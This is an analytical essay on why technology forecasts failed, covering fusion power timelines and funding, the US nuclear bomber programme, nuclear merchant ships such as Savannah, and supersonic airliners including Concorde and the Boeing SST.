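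In the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, Congress set the goal of demonstrating fusion power by 2000. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, calls this 20-year timeline the most optimistic that Congress ever considered, and notes that periods of 40 to 50 years were being cited only a few years later. By 1993, the Department of Energy was aiming for a demonstration plant by 2025, which has also passed, and a commercial plant by about 2040 (AIP, *Department of Energy FY94 Budget*, 1993).

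### How many years away

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke that fusion is always thirty years away. They collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 and recorded each one's estimate of the years until a demonstration or commercial plant. From these estimates, they concluded that fusion was 19.3 years away thirty years before their paper, 28.3 years away twenty years before, 27.8 years away ten years before, and 17.8 years away when they wrote.

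These four waits are points on a smooth curve fitted to the forecasts for a demonstration plant, read at 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022. Adding each wait to its year gives expected dates of 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The date slipped by almost three decades between 1992 and 2012, then did not change. A sound forecast should at least keep its date fixed, though Takeda and colleagues see the shorter wait as progress.

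They also fitted straight lines. Their regression table gives slopes of −0.2521 for demonstration and −0.4319 for commercial plants. Their discussion swaps the two slopes but then describes the results as the table has them. By the table's figures, the expected wait shortened by 2.5 years per decade for demonstration and 4.3 for commercial plants. It would have shortened by ten years per decade if the expected date had not moved. Neither slope is statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21 and 0.17). The curves fit better, but a curve with one peak has to fall after it, and few publications determine how steeply.

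The sample has bigger problems. The search was not systematic, as Takeda and colleagues acknowledge, and about a dozen of the 45 entries just repeat the joke. One of these, the remark that fusion "has been 50 years away since I was a boy", is counted as a 50-year forecast made in 2003. The 2005 and 2012 editions of one book both say that a plant could supply the grid within 30 years, and this unrevised sentence is counted as two forecasts. Another entry is classed as a forecast of a demonstration plant in 15 years, but its date is when an experiment was due to sustain a fusion reaction. The list does contain real forecasts whose dates have arrived. A 2005 paper gave 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant, and a 2016 paper described commercial fusion electricity as probably ten years away.

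Turchi (2022), a physicist with sixty years in the field, offers a different rule in his letter *Fusion power's future*. He recalls that the reactor was ten years away when the research was ten years old, and thirty years away when it was thirty. In 2001, when the American programme was fifty, the fitted curve put the wait for commercial plants at 53 years. But the curve for demonstration plants never rose above 29.2 years. By 2022 both waits were shortening while the programme grew older, so Turchi's rule describes the first fifty years better than the last twenty.

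### The money

In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion centre, gives the usual defence of the old forecasters. He writes that governments funded the field at a "sub-critical level" for much of its history. The oil crisis of the 1970s brought a surge of money, but budgets collapsed when energy prices fell in the 1980s.

The record supports his claim about funding. *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* lists American spending by year and includes the price indices needed to convert it to the 1978 dollars used in the ERDA plan.

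| Year | Level II | Level III | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $303 million | $410 million | $332 million |
| 1984 | $413 million | $648 million | $315 million |
| 1990 | $613 million | $746 million | $173 million |
| 1998 | $683 million | $654 million | $105 million |
| Total, 1978–1998 | $10.9 billion | $15.5 billion | $4.6 billion |

Spending on magnetic fusion was above level II in 1978 and 1979, fell below it in 1980 and never recovered. By 1998, when level III was supposed to produce a working reactor, the programme had received 30% of the money that level required. The programme had also been shrinking since the mid-1980s, whereas even level I was based on steady support. For 1996 Congress appropriated 40% less than the department had requested and told it to concentrate on science. Two years later Congress ended American participation in ITER, the international reactor project,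 which the country later rejoined.

The 1976 plan therefore meets the test for a genuine funding condition, since its planners stated the required funding in advance and did not receive it. Lack of funding does not excuse the earlier forecasts, however, because Bhabha and Cockcroft attached no budget to theirs and the obstacles were in the physics. Post describes two of these obstacles. One was that in the first magnetic bottles, the whole plasma slid sideways across the field and hit the wall within microseconds. Researchers fixed this around 1961 by reshaping the field so that it grew stronger in every direction away from the plasma.

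After that, smaller turbulent motions still let heat escape within milliseconds. For years the losses seemed to follow a rule proposed by the physicist David Bohm, in which confinement worsens as the plasma gets hotter and improves only in proportion to the magnetic field. Standard theory predicted that it would improve with the square of the field. A reactor that followed Bohm's rule would have been hopeless. In the late 1960s the Soviet tokamak T-3 did better than the rule predicted, holding a plasma of about 10 million degrees for about ten milliseconds. Until then no forecaster had good evidence that magnetic confinement could work.

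Post's own forecast is a clearer test, because his funding condition was met. Adjusted for inflation, the American magnetic fusion budget rose almost sevenfold between 1971 and 1977 and stayed at about six times its 1971 level until 1984. But the first applications he expected in the 1980s did not arrive or come close to arriving.

The ERDA planners knew how much they were assuming. The best plasmas of 1976 had electrons at 10 to 20 million degrees, and a reactor needed about 100 million. Experimenters were heating plasmas with beams of 0.3 megawatts, and a reactor might need 100 or more. The planners noted that theory predicted a significant change in how plasma loses heat at temperatures just above those already reached. They also did not know how to stop atoms from the walls entering the plasma and cooling it. The plan required progress on 21 subjects, and 17 of them were engineering problems,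 including breeding tritium, which barely exists in nature, and developing materials that could survive the reactor's neutrons.

Teller told the Geneva conference in 1958 that "there will be surprises", and some came in the early 1980s. Confinement got worse as experimenters added heating power, and in 1982 a German team accidentally discovered a plasma state that held heat about twice as long. The large American tokamak in the plan, TFTR, was built to reach break-even in the fuel, but its best shots in the 1990s had a fuel gain of about 0.27.

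The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Livermore in California, is a fusion project that did get its funding. The American nuclear weapons programme paid about $3.5 billion for it. NIF's managers aimed, by the autumn of 2012, to get more fusion energy out of a fuel pellet than the laser put in, and they succeeded in December 2022. NIF is a different kind of machine from those in the 1976 plan, so its ten-year delay is only indirect evidence about tokamaks.

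The plan also underestimated costs. ERDA allowed $1.2 billion for building the demonstration reactor, a little over $4 billion in today's money. ITER, a tokamak in southern France, has cost its members more than €20 billion, and it will generate no electricity. Full funding at level III would probably have produced a large experimental reactor some decades before ITER, and with it earlier results on confinement, but a power station by 1998 seems much less likely.

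Slow progress also discouraged spending. Department of Energy officials told GAO, Congress's auditing agency, that they spent little on commercialising fusion largely because the technology was immature. Paz-Soldan is right that the programme stagnated for lack of money, but Congress had been funding it since 1951 and had seen several forecast dates pass.

| Forecast | Due | Condition on money | Type of error |
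|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha: fusion power | 1975 | None | Capability |
| Cockcroft: break-even | About 1968 | None | Capability |
| Rose: fusion on the grid | 1993–2003 | None reported | Capability |
| Post: first applications | 1980s | Growing budgets, which came | Capability |
| 1976 plan, level III | 1998 | $15.5 billion, of which 30% came | Condition not met |
| Act of 1980: demonstration | 2000 | Implied, and not met | Condition not met |
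| Department of Energy, 1993: demonstration | 2025 | Implied, and not met | Condition not met |

Strictly, the last three are capability errors too, but with the condition unmet they hardly test the forecasters.

### Fusion in 2026

NIF has the highest fuel gain. In April 2025 it released 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.1. Holdren estimates that the fusion energy could have generated about 5 megajoules of electricity, an eightieth of what the shot consumed. NIF fires one to three shots a day, and a power station would need about ten a second. Its fuel pellets cost around $10,000 each when Holdren last checked, and a power station could afford only a few cents each.

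No tokamak has reached a fuel gain of 1. JET released 69 megajoules of fusion energy in one shot in 2023, the most of any tokamak, but its best gain, about 0.67, dates from 1997. JET has since closed. Other tokamaks have held plasmas for longer. In February 2025 the French tokamak WEST held one for 22 minutes, at about half the temperature a reactor needs and without tritium. A power station needs high gain and a long-lasting plasma at the same time.

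ITER is designed to reach a fuel gain of 10. In 2018 its managers still planned to switch it on in 2025. Under the schedule they announced in 2024, research begins in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039. ITER is late mainly for engineering and organisational reasons, including defects in major components, and its plasma physics remains untested.

Private companies forecast much earlier dates. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) cites an industry survey in which most firms expected a commercially viable plant by 2035 and some before 2030. Fusion companies raised nearly $9 billion between 2021 and 2025, so lack of money explains delays less well than it did. Their first deadlines have slipped. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts, planned in 2021 to run it in 2025 and later moved the date to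 2027. Helion promised to demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but the machine meant to do so started up only that December. The company has a contract to supply Microsoft from 2028. The Canadian company General Fusion planned a large demonstration machine in England for 2025 but did not build it. Delays of about two years would be minor for this field, but these are delays to experiments, and the dates for power stations have not yet arrived.

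US government support for fusion is mixed. In April 2026 Axios' *Record fusion funding lands as Trump eyes cuts* (2026) reported the largest fusion investment in the history of ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for risky research, along with a proposal to cut the main fusion science budget from $805 million to $755 million. Two months later the department published a final road map for the infrastructure to commercialise fusion within a decade, which Marshall described in *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity* (2026). Prices are about three and a half times their 1978 level, so even $805 million is worth only a little over half of what level III required in its first year.

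Researchers disagree about the main obstacle. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* (May 2026), Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory says it is materials, because the walls, magnets and fuel targets must survive conditions that no existing machine sustains for long. Shutaro Takeda, who led the count of forecasts and co-founded a fusion company, says it is integrating all the parts into one reliable plant. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs another fusion company, blames decades of inadequate funding and expects a machine with a plant gain above 1 within ten years.

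Holdren would bet against a successful commercial fusion reactor before 2050. Even with a plant gain above 1, price would remain an obstacle. He expects construction to account for most of the price of fusion electricity, as it does for today's nuclear plants, however cheap the fuel. All the studies he has worked on found that it would be very hard to make fusion electricity cheaper than fission electricity.

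## Nuclear-powered ships, aircraft and cars

Fission, unlike fusion, was already in practical use in the 1950s. The American submarine Nautilus went to sea under reactor power in January 1955, and reactors were soon supplying public grids. People who forecast nuclear planes, cars and cargo ships were therefore extrapolating from working reactors. In 1945 David Dietz, a newspaper science editor, wrote that a car would run for a year on a pellet the size of a vitamin pill. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) told science writers that their children would "travel effortlessly over the seas and under them and through the air". No aircraft or car ever ran on a reactor, and although four cargo ships did, hardly any shipping company wanted one.

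### The nuclear bomber

The US Air Force wanted a bomber that could reach any target by any route without refuelling. GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* puts the cost of the attempt, from 1946 to 1961, at $1,040 million, split almost evenly between the Air Force and the AEC. The forecasts began before anyone knew whether a reactor could drive a jet engine. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* (2024), the Air Force insisted in 1947 that it needed only five years to get from paper plans to a flight. Physicists including Robert Oppenheimer thought this was close to lunacy. In 1948 the Lexington Project, a panel MIT assembled at the AEC's request, estimated that nuclear flight would take fifteen years and cost well over $1 billion.

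| Forecast made | By | First nuclear flight | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Air Force | 1952 | 5 |
| 1948 | Lexington Project | About 1963 | 15 |
| 1952 | Air Force | 1956–57 | 4–5 |
| 1955 | General Electric | Late 1960 | 5 |
| 1957 | Air Force | 1963–64 | 6–7 |
| 1960 | Air Force | 1965 | 5 |

Apart from the Lexington estimate, the first flight was always four to seven years away.

The engines ran on the ground. General Electric, the main contractor, used what it called a direct cycle, in which air from the jet's compressor passes through the reactor, picks up heat and drives the turbine. The company's final account, *Comprehensive Technical Report, General Electric Direct-Air-Cycle Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (Thornton and Rothstein, 1962), dates the first run of a jet engine on reactor heat alone to January 1956. The test reactor used in that run operated at high power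 for 151 hours against a design target of 100. By 1959 a later reactor, with its parts arranged as in an aircraft, was driving two engines. But the first assembly weighed eighty tons and travelled by rail, and its designers had made no attempt to keep it small or light.

The NB-36H, a converted bomber, carried a reactor in its bomb bay on 47 flights between 1955 and 1957. Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025) gives 215 hours in the air, with the reactor running for 89 of them. Ordinary engines drove the plane throughout, and engineers used the reactor to measure radiation and test the shielding for the crew of five. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! USAF-51-5712* lists 12 tons of lead and rubber around the cockpit and almost 16 tons of reactor, which together made up about a sixth of the plane's take-off mass of 163 tonnes. Sources put the reactor's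 power at one or three megawatts, while a bomber would have needed many tens of megawatts. Even with a reactor this small, weight limits left its top, bottom and sides unshielded, according to Brookings' *Converted B-36 Bomber (NB-36H)*.

### Why shielding was so heavy

A rough calculation shows how heavy an aircraft reactor's shielding would be. A reactor gives off neutrons, which water stops fairly well, and gamma rays, which need something dense. About 5 centimetres of lead cuts gamma rays to a tenth. If an aircraft reactor needed them cut ten-million-fold, it would take seven such layers, or 35 centimetres. Around a core 1.5 metres across, that much lead would weigh about 43 tonnes, not counting any shielding against neutrons.

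The obvious remedy is a smaller core. With a core 1 metre across, the lead weighs about 23 tonnes. But the smaller core has only 30% of the volume, so each litre must produce 3.4 times as much heat, and the fuel and its casing must survive that. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which did much of the shielding research, also described how smaller shields made the materials problems harder. One of the programme's two engine designs, the direct cycle, needed a large core and a heavy shield because air carries heat away poorly. The other, from Pratt & Whitney, carried the heat in liquid metal, which allowed a smaller core, but as late as 1959 nobody had run a reactor with that coolant and the alloy to contain it was still under development.

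The other remedy was to put some of the shielding around the reactor and the rest around the crew. Andrew Kalitinsky, who led nuclear work at the aircraft maker Convair, explained in an article reproduced in *Details on the NX2* that full shielding of the reactor was possible but would make the plane much heavier for the same thrust. With a divided shield, each cubic foot of cabin needed between 50 and 500 pounds of shielding, so a 200-cubic-foot cabin would need between 4.5 and 45 tonnes. Because the reactor was only partly shielded, nobody could safely walk up to the aircraft after it landed. Engineers built a shielded vehicle called the Beetle to pull reactors out of parked bombers and an $8 million hangar for this work, but the hangar never held an aircraft.

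### Why the bomber never flew

Unsteady funding is the best excuse for the missed dates. In April 1953 the National Security Council cancelled the existing programme as unnecessary, including the flight planned for 1956–57. Funding resumed in 1955, and that March the Air Force issued a requirement for a nuclear bomber that could cruise just below the speed of sound, dash above it, and be in service during 1963. The government cancelled that bomber in December 1956, partly for budget reasons, but the head of the programme office later told Congress that the available materials could not meet the requirement. By the designers' own predictions, the aircraft had become too heavy and its supersonic dash too short.

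Getting any reactor-powered plane into the air was an easier target. Pentagon officials judged in 1959 that the programme was still at least four years from flying an engine "which can just barely fly". President Kennedy ended it in March 1961, saying that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. Thornton and Rothstein describe the work as on schedule and say it ended because the military had no specific requirement for the slower, long-endurance plane being developed. They were writing for the contractor, but their explanation is compatible with Kennedy's. The Lexington panel had warned in 1948 that guided missiles might make the bomber obsolete by the time it was ready, and by 1961 missiles had largely done so.

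The aircraft forecasts with dates before 1961 are capability errors under the rule of the earliest failure. The Lexington estimate did better than the others. It put the cost at well over $1 billion, and the programme had spent barely $1 billion when it stopped, two years before the panel's forecast date.

A working nuclear-powered bomber would probably have gone unused as well. Charles Wilson, Eisenhower's first defence secretary, said that even if everything had worked perfectly "it still would have been a bum airplane". In 1957 AEC safety staff burned a spent fuel element in jet fuel to see what a crash would do. The first fire released essentially nothing. In a second test, a furnace melted the fuel within ninety seconds, and the fuel gave off radioactive caesium. In December 1958 the AEC decided that no nuclear test flight could start from any of its sites, and told the Air Force to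 fly from a coast or an island and only over the ocean.

### Cars and locomotives

The shielding problem is worse in small vehicles, because the thickness of a shield depends only weakly on the reactor's power. A powerful car would need about 1 megawatt of heat, a hundredth of the bomber's 100 megawatts. Its reactor would give off a hundredth of the radiation, which saves two of the seven layers of lead. Even around a core only half a metre across, the remaining 25 centimetres of lead would weigh 5 tonnes, more than twice as much as a large American car of the 1950s. The car would need more lead than this, because the driver would sit a metre or two from the core, while a bomber's crew sat as far forward as the designers could put them.

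Ford's Nucleon of 1958 was a scale model of a car with space for a reactor behind the cabin. Its designers imagined 5,000 miles between changes of fuel and assumed that somebody would invent lighter shielding. A locomotive is a better candidate for a reactor, since extra weight helps it grip the rails. In 1954 Lyle Borst, a physicist at the University of Utah, designed a 7,000-horsepower locomotive that would weigh 360 tons, including about 200 tons of shielding, but nobody built it. Forecasts of nuclear cars and locomotives are therefore clear capability errors, although French electric trains have run largely on electricity from nuclear power stations since the 1980s.

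### NS Savannah

A ship can carry a reactor shield of any reasonable weight. President Eisenhower proposed a nuclear merchant ship in April 1955, and the government completed Savannah in 1962 for $46.9 million, including $28.3 million for the reactor and its first fuel. The ship carried 8,498 tons of cargo at 21 knots and had cabins for 60 passengers.

The ship was a demonstration that nobody expected to make a profit, and the forecasts were about her successors. *NS Savannah Operating Experience*, a technical review of the first year, discussed the role of the nuclear ships that would "follow in the wake of the Savannah". *Lessons of Savannah* concluded that ports might eventually drop all restrictions on nuclear ships, that later ships would need crews of about the usual size, and that insurance would be no obstacle. When commercial service began in 1965, the Maritime Administration, which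 owned the ship, said one of its aims was to train people for key jobs on future nuclear vessels.

The Savannah performed well technically. It sailed about 90,000 miles and visited 55 ports in three years of demonstration voyages, then covered another 240,000 miles in three years of ordinary cargo work. Its worst interruption came in 1963, when the engineers, who had trained for the reactor, shut the ship down because deck officers had won higher pay than theirs. The government changed operators and trained a new crew, which took most of a year.

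GAO's *Costs of Operating the Nuclear Merchant Ship Savannah*, published in 1970, shows what the reactor did to the accounts. The operator chartered the ship for one dollar a year. Freight revenue covered nearly four-fifths of the cost of running her, and the government paid the rest, along with a set of costs that only a nuclear ship has:

| Average yearly cost to the government, 1965–68 | |
|---|---|
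| Ship's operating loss, overhead and operator's fee | About $1.0 million |
| Nuclear crew training | $0.30 million |
| Nuclear shore staff | $0.41 million |
| Nuclear servicing yard | $1.16 million |
| Total | About $2.9 million |

A comparable oil-burning ship on the same route usually received about $2 million less in subsidy. The total also leaves out depreciation and the cost of the uranium. Savannah had a crew of 67, including 27 who needed nuclear training, while comparable ships had crews of 46 to 55.

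The reactor's benefit was the oil it saved. An oil-fired ship of Savannah's 20,000 horsepower would have burned about 4.5 tons an hour, or some 17,000 tons a year at 21 knots and 80,000 miles. That oil would have cost about $350,000 at the $20 a ton charged when Savannah retired. Supporters fairly pointed out that one ship was carrying the overheads of a fleet, and officials told GAO that the servicing yard could easily handle ten ships. Even if ten ships had shared the yard and the shore staff, each would have paid about $460,000 a year for nuclear support, including its own crew training, which is more than the oil was worth even with a free reactor. Interest at 5% on the actual cost of the reactor and fuel adds another $1.4 million a year.

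The fiscal 1971 budget proposed laying up the *Savannah*. *Technical, Operational and Economic Report on the N.S. Savannah* (Crook and Patterson, 1971) records six voyages in the year to July 1970, five to the Mediterranean and one to the Far East. The ship left service soon afterwards. By 1974 oil cost about $80 a ton. At that price the yearly saving would have been $1.4 million, enough to cover support for one ship in a fleet of ten and leave about $0.9 million towards the reactor. A later generation of cheaper reactors might have broken even.

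The forecast of nuclear merchant fleets was a deployment error if the capability it required was a reactor that could drive a cargo ship safely on a normal schedule, because Savannah had one. It was a capability error if a nuclear ship also had to cost no more than an ordinary one, since no nuclear ship of the 1960s did. The first reading fits the forecasters' words better, because they expected costs to fall once other owners adopted nuclear ships.

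### Otto Hahn, Mutsu and Sevmorput

West Germany's ore carrier Otto Hahn sailed on nuclear power from 1968 to 1979 and covered about 650,000 nautical miles without serious technical trouble. The ship cost too much to run, and its owners replaced the reactor with diesel engines.

Japan's Mutsu first had a capability problem. Neutrons leaked through a gap in the reactor's shield during her first powered trial, in September 1974. The leak was small, but fishermen who feared for their catch kept her out of her home port for more than six weeks. Repairs and arguments over where to berth her took most of the next sixteen years. She completed her trials in the early 1990s, never carried commercial cargo, and then had her reactor removed too.

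The Soviet Sevmorput, finished in 1988, carries barges and containers along Russia's Arctic coast. Dockworkers and residents in several Soviet Pacific ports at first refused to let it in. It is the only one of the four ships to have kept its nuclear propulsion, and it was still working in the 2020s.

Governments never agreed on who would pay for an accident. A convention signed in Brussels in 1962 would have made the operator of a nuclear ship liable up to a fixed limit, but it never came into force, partly because it also covered warships. A nuclear ship therefore needed a separate agreement with nearly every country it visited. Private insurance was less of a problem. GAO found so few claims on Savannah's policy that it advised the government to stop buying the insurance.

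### Submarines, icebreakers and power stations

Navies willingly paid more for nuclear submarines because they can stay submerged for months, whereas diesel submarines have to come up regularly to run their engines and recharge their batteries. The congressional hearings *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1970* put the yearly operating cost of Skate-class nuclear submarines at 356% of the cost for comparable diesel boats in 1961 and 196% in 1970. These figures cover mainly overhauls, alterations and reactor cores. The US Navy stopped building diesel submarines despite the higher cost of nuclear ones.

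GAO's *Nuclear or Conventional Power for Surface Combatant Ships?* (1977) found that most military experts favoured reactors for submarines and large aircraft carriers but disagreed about the cruisers, frigates and destroyers that escort the carriers. For the same money, conventional escorts gave the US Navy more firepower, while nuclear escorts gave it more mobility and less dependence on supply ships. The navy built nine nuclear cruisers and had retired them all by 1999.

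Icebreakers are the main civilian success. The Soviet Union put the first nuclear one, Lenin, into service in 1959, and Soviet and Russian yards have since built more than a dozen. An oil-fired icebreaker of 75,000 horsepower would burn over 300 tonnes of fuel a day on a coast with few places to refuel. A freighter crossing the Atlantic refuels at either end, so the extra endurance of a reactor is worth almost nothing to its owner.

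Nuclear electricity in the United States is a case of partial adoption. In the early 1970s the AEC expected about a thousand reactors to be supplying the country by 2000. The actual number was 104, with a capacity of about 98 gigawatts, and they produced a fifth of the country's electricity. The reactors worked, and most of them worked better with age. But the forecast assumed that demand for electricity would keep doubling every ten years, and growth slowed sharply after the oil crisis of 1973. Building costs also rose several times over, and utilities cancelled more than a hundred orders. Because the technology had plainly reached its technical threshold, the forecast was a deployment error, though rising costs were partly responsible.

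### Nuclear shipping in 2026

Shipbuilders have returned to nuclear power because shipping has few other ways to stop burning oil. The Chinese shipyard Jiangnan presented a design for a nuclear ship carrying 24,000 containers in 2023, and South Korea's HD Korea Shipbuilding showed one for 15,000 containers in 2025. Neither ship is in service. Core Power, a British company, plans floating power stations for the mid-2030s and ships after that.

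The economics have improved since Savannah. A very large container ship can burn 200 tonnes of oil a day, so at $500 a tonne and 250 days at sea its fuel costs about $25 million a year. At 8% interest over 25 years, saving all of that would cover about $270 million spent on the reactor, uranium, training and support. Nobody has built a commercial marine reactor of the new kinds, so any estimate of whether one would fit that budget is a guess. A charge on ships' carbon emissions would raise the budget, but members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, postponed their vote on one in October 2025.

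The IMO adopted its safety code for nuclear merchant ships in 1981. The code covers only pressurised-water reactors, the type that the first four ships used, while several of the new designs use molten salt. The IMO's safety committee agreed in 2025 to revise the code. Under the treaty on safety at sea, the owner of a nuclear ship must send a safety assessment to each country well before a visit, and the port can impose special checks before letting the ship in.

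## Supersonic passenger flight

Concorde, an airliner that Britain and France developed together, carried paying passengers at twice the speed of sound from January 1976 to October 2003. Like the Savannah, it worked, but few operators wanted one. The British Aircraft Corporation (BAC), one of its two manufacturers, had expected to sell at least 250, but the two companies sold nine.

Mach 1 is the speed of sound, about 660 miles an hour at cruising height. Concorde cruised at Mach 2, or about 1,350 miles an hour, and the Boeing 747 at Mach 0.85, or about 560. In the 1960s the industry called any airliner faster than Mach 1 a supersonic transport, or SST.

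### The forecasts

In 1961 the American manufacturer Douglas publicised a design for a Mach 3 airliner that could be flying by 1970, and forecast a market for hundreds of them, according to AirVectors. In 1967, speakers at a technical conference of the International Air Transport Association (IATA) predicted sales of 1,250 supersonic transports (SSTs) between 1972 and 1978. The British Aircraft Corporation (BAC) expected to sell 250 or more of these, according to FlightGlobal. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing, which was designing an American SST called the 2707, used an estimate of about 500 American aircraft by 1990, which assumed that SSTs would not fly faster than sound over land.

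British ministers avoided saying how many Concordes they expected to sell. In March 1968 a member of Parliament asked how the government had worked out that 450 would sell, and a minister replied that neither he nor the technology minister, Tony Benn, had forecast a total (Hansard, the official record of debates, 1968). A month later Benn expected sales "in substantial numbers" but thought it premature to give a minimum or maximum. The usual estimate of the market was about 350. By 1974, after airlines had already turned the aircraft down, the Treasury was counting on nine orders and at most five more.

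Airlines reserved up to 100 Concordes, and AirlineRatings counts 122 delivery positions for Boeing's supersonic transport from 26 airlines. These reservations were weak evidence of demand because holding a place in the queue cost far less than buying an aircraft. According to *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (Bugos, 1976), American airlines had just spent billions on their first jets and would probably have preferred to wait 10 to 15 years.

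The forecasters had some grounds for confidence. Faster aircraft had sold well in the past, and forecasts of air traffic had been too low. American domestic traffic in 1957 was double what one public agency had predicted in 1950. People inside Boeing also expected the SST to take over long-distance travel. Joe Sutter, who led the design of the 747, had difficulty recruiting engineers for it, and Boeing made the cabin wide enough for two freight containers side by side because it expected the 747 to end up carrying cargo.

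Governments also forecast with a rival in mind. In 1962 Najeeb Halaby, the head of the FAA, warned President Kennedy that the United States would lose over 50,000 jobs if the Concorde succeeded. According to the historian Mel Horwitch, he added that an American president might one day fly in a foreign aircraft.

### Drag and fuel

An aircraft flying faster than sound makes shock waves, which add drag and so require more fuel. The ratio of lift to drag was about 17 for the 747 and 7.5 for Concorde at Mach 2. Lift equals weight in level flight, so Concorde needed about 2.3 times as much thrust per tonne as the 747. It also weighed about twice as much per seat, at 185 tonnes for 100 passengers, compared with 333 tonnes for about 370 on the 747. Jet engines become more efficient at higher speeds, and Concorde's engines at Mach 2 were about a third more efficient than the 747's, which offset some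 of the extra fuel use.

Fuel burned per seat-mile is proportional to weight per seat times drag per unit of lift, divided by engine efficiency. Compared with the 747, Concorde had about 2 times the weight per seat, 2.3 times the drag per unit of lift and 1.33 times the engine efficiency, so by this rough calculation it burned about 3.5 times as much fuel per seat-mile. The usual consumption figures, 13 passenger-miles per US gallon for Concorde and 39 for the 747, give a ratio of 3. At those rates, the 3,460-mile flight between London and New York used about 260 gallons per seat on Concorde and about 90 on the 747.

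| Year | Jet fuel, per US gallon | Concorde, per seat | 747, per seat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | About $0.12 | $31 | $11 | $20 |
| 1976 | About $0.32 | $83 | $29 | $54 |
| 1981 | About $1.00 | $260 | $90 | $170 |

In 1972 the difference was roughly a tenth of an ordinary one-way economy fare, which many travellers might have paid to save three or four hours. By 1981 it was far beyond that. But rising oil prices cannot explain why airlines stopped wanting Concorde, because Pan American and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, nine months before the oil embargo.

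Fuel was only part of the cost. The economic case for speed was that a faster aircraft makes more trips, so the airline spreads its price and its crew's wages over more passengers. William Magruder, who directed the American programme, told the National Press Club that the 2707 would do about twice the work of a 747 with two thirds of the seats (*The SST and the Good Earth* (1970)). This is consistent with the aircraft's figures, since 273 seats at 1,800 miles an hour produce about 490,000 seat-miles an hour, compared with about 207,000 for a 747. Concorde, with 100 seats at 1,350 miles an hour, produced only 135,000, about two thirds of the 747's output, and cost an airline at least as much to buy. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, a 1980 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that speed had always offered higher productivity but had raised operating costs too much.

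### The sonic boom and the Oklahoma City tests

A supersonic aircraft's shock waves reach the ground as a double bang all along its route. Engineers measure this boom by how much it briefly raises the air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Concorde's boom was about 2 psf, a thousandth of normal air pressure, but the pressure rose almost instantly and rattled windows.

From February to July 1964 the FAA tested whether Americans would put up with this. Military jets flew over Oklahoma City eight times a day, in the morning and early afternoon, and made 1,253 booms. The National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago interviewed almost 3,000 adults three times each, presenting the interviews as a general survey about life in the area. Borsky (1965), in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*, reported these results:

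| | To 19 April | To 14 June | To 25 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average boom under the flight path | 1.13 psf | 1.23 psf | 1.60 psf |
| More than a little annoyed | 37% | 44% | 56% |
| Felt like complaining | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| Could live with eight booms a day | Over 90% | 81% | 73% |

Both sides could cite these figures. After six months, nearly three quarters of residents still thought they could live with the booms, but more than half were seriously annoyed, and acceptance fell in every round. Borsky attributed the rising annoyance mainly to the stronger booms but said longer exposure might have contributed. The test cannot separate the two effects because the FAA made the booms stronger as the months passed.

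The test probably made the boom look more acceptable than it would have been across the country. Almost a third of residents had personal or family connections with aviation, there were no booms at night, and the average boom was weaker than Concorde's. Borsky found that acceptance depended heavily on people's opinions about the project. At the end, 92% of those who thought that the SST was essential, that local booms were necessary and that they did no damage could accept eight booms a day, compared with 57% of those with the opposite views.

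Fewer than 5% of Oklahoma City residents called the FAA's complaint office, but 70% did not know where to complain. Over 40% believed the booms had damaged their homes, although engineers found no significant damage in the instrumented test houses. According to Jalopnik's *Why The Air Force Bombarded Oklahoma City With Sonic Booms*, the FAA received 9,594 complaints of damage to buildings and paid $12,845.32 to 229 people. The article also says the backlash ended the test early, though the test ran for almost all of its planned six months.

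An SST's boom covers a strip about 50 miles wide, so a 2,400-mile flight across the United States would cover 120,000 square miles, home to some 8 million people at the average population density of 1970. If the route had eight flights a day and those people reacted as Oklahoma City residents did, about 2 million of them would have found the booms unacceptable.

### The vote of 1971 and the ban of 1973

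President Kennedy announced the American supersonic transport program on 5 June 1963, the day after Pan American disclosed its options on six Concordes. The government offered to pay 75% of the cost, up to $750 million, with manufacturers paying the rest. Within two weeks four of them, including General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, told the FAA they did not expect to take part on those terms. The government later raised its share to 90%.

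Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966 with a wing that swung back in flight. In October 1968 it replaced this with a fixed wing, which would probably have made the sonic boom 40% stronger. Bugos attributes the growth of public opposition largely to this change. In March 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype, both houses of Congress voted to end funding, the Senate by 51 to 46.

The forecast of 500 American SSTs therefore had a funding condition that was not met, like the fusion plan of 1976. Unlike fusion, however, a comparable project, Concorde, did get its money. Britain had doubts about Concorde as early as 1964, but its 1962 treaty with France had no provision for one side to withdraw. According to *A Treaty too Far?*, a study of the negotiations, officials argued that cancelling would probably cost even more than continuing. Both governments paid to the end, and airlines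 still did not buy the aircraft. Magruder claimed that the 2707 would have an economic advantage of 21 to 27% over Concorde. Even if the full 27% had been fuel savings, the 2707 would have burned more than twice as much fuel per seat as a 747.

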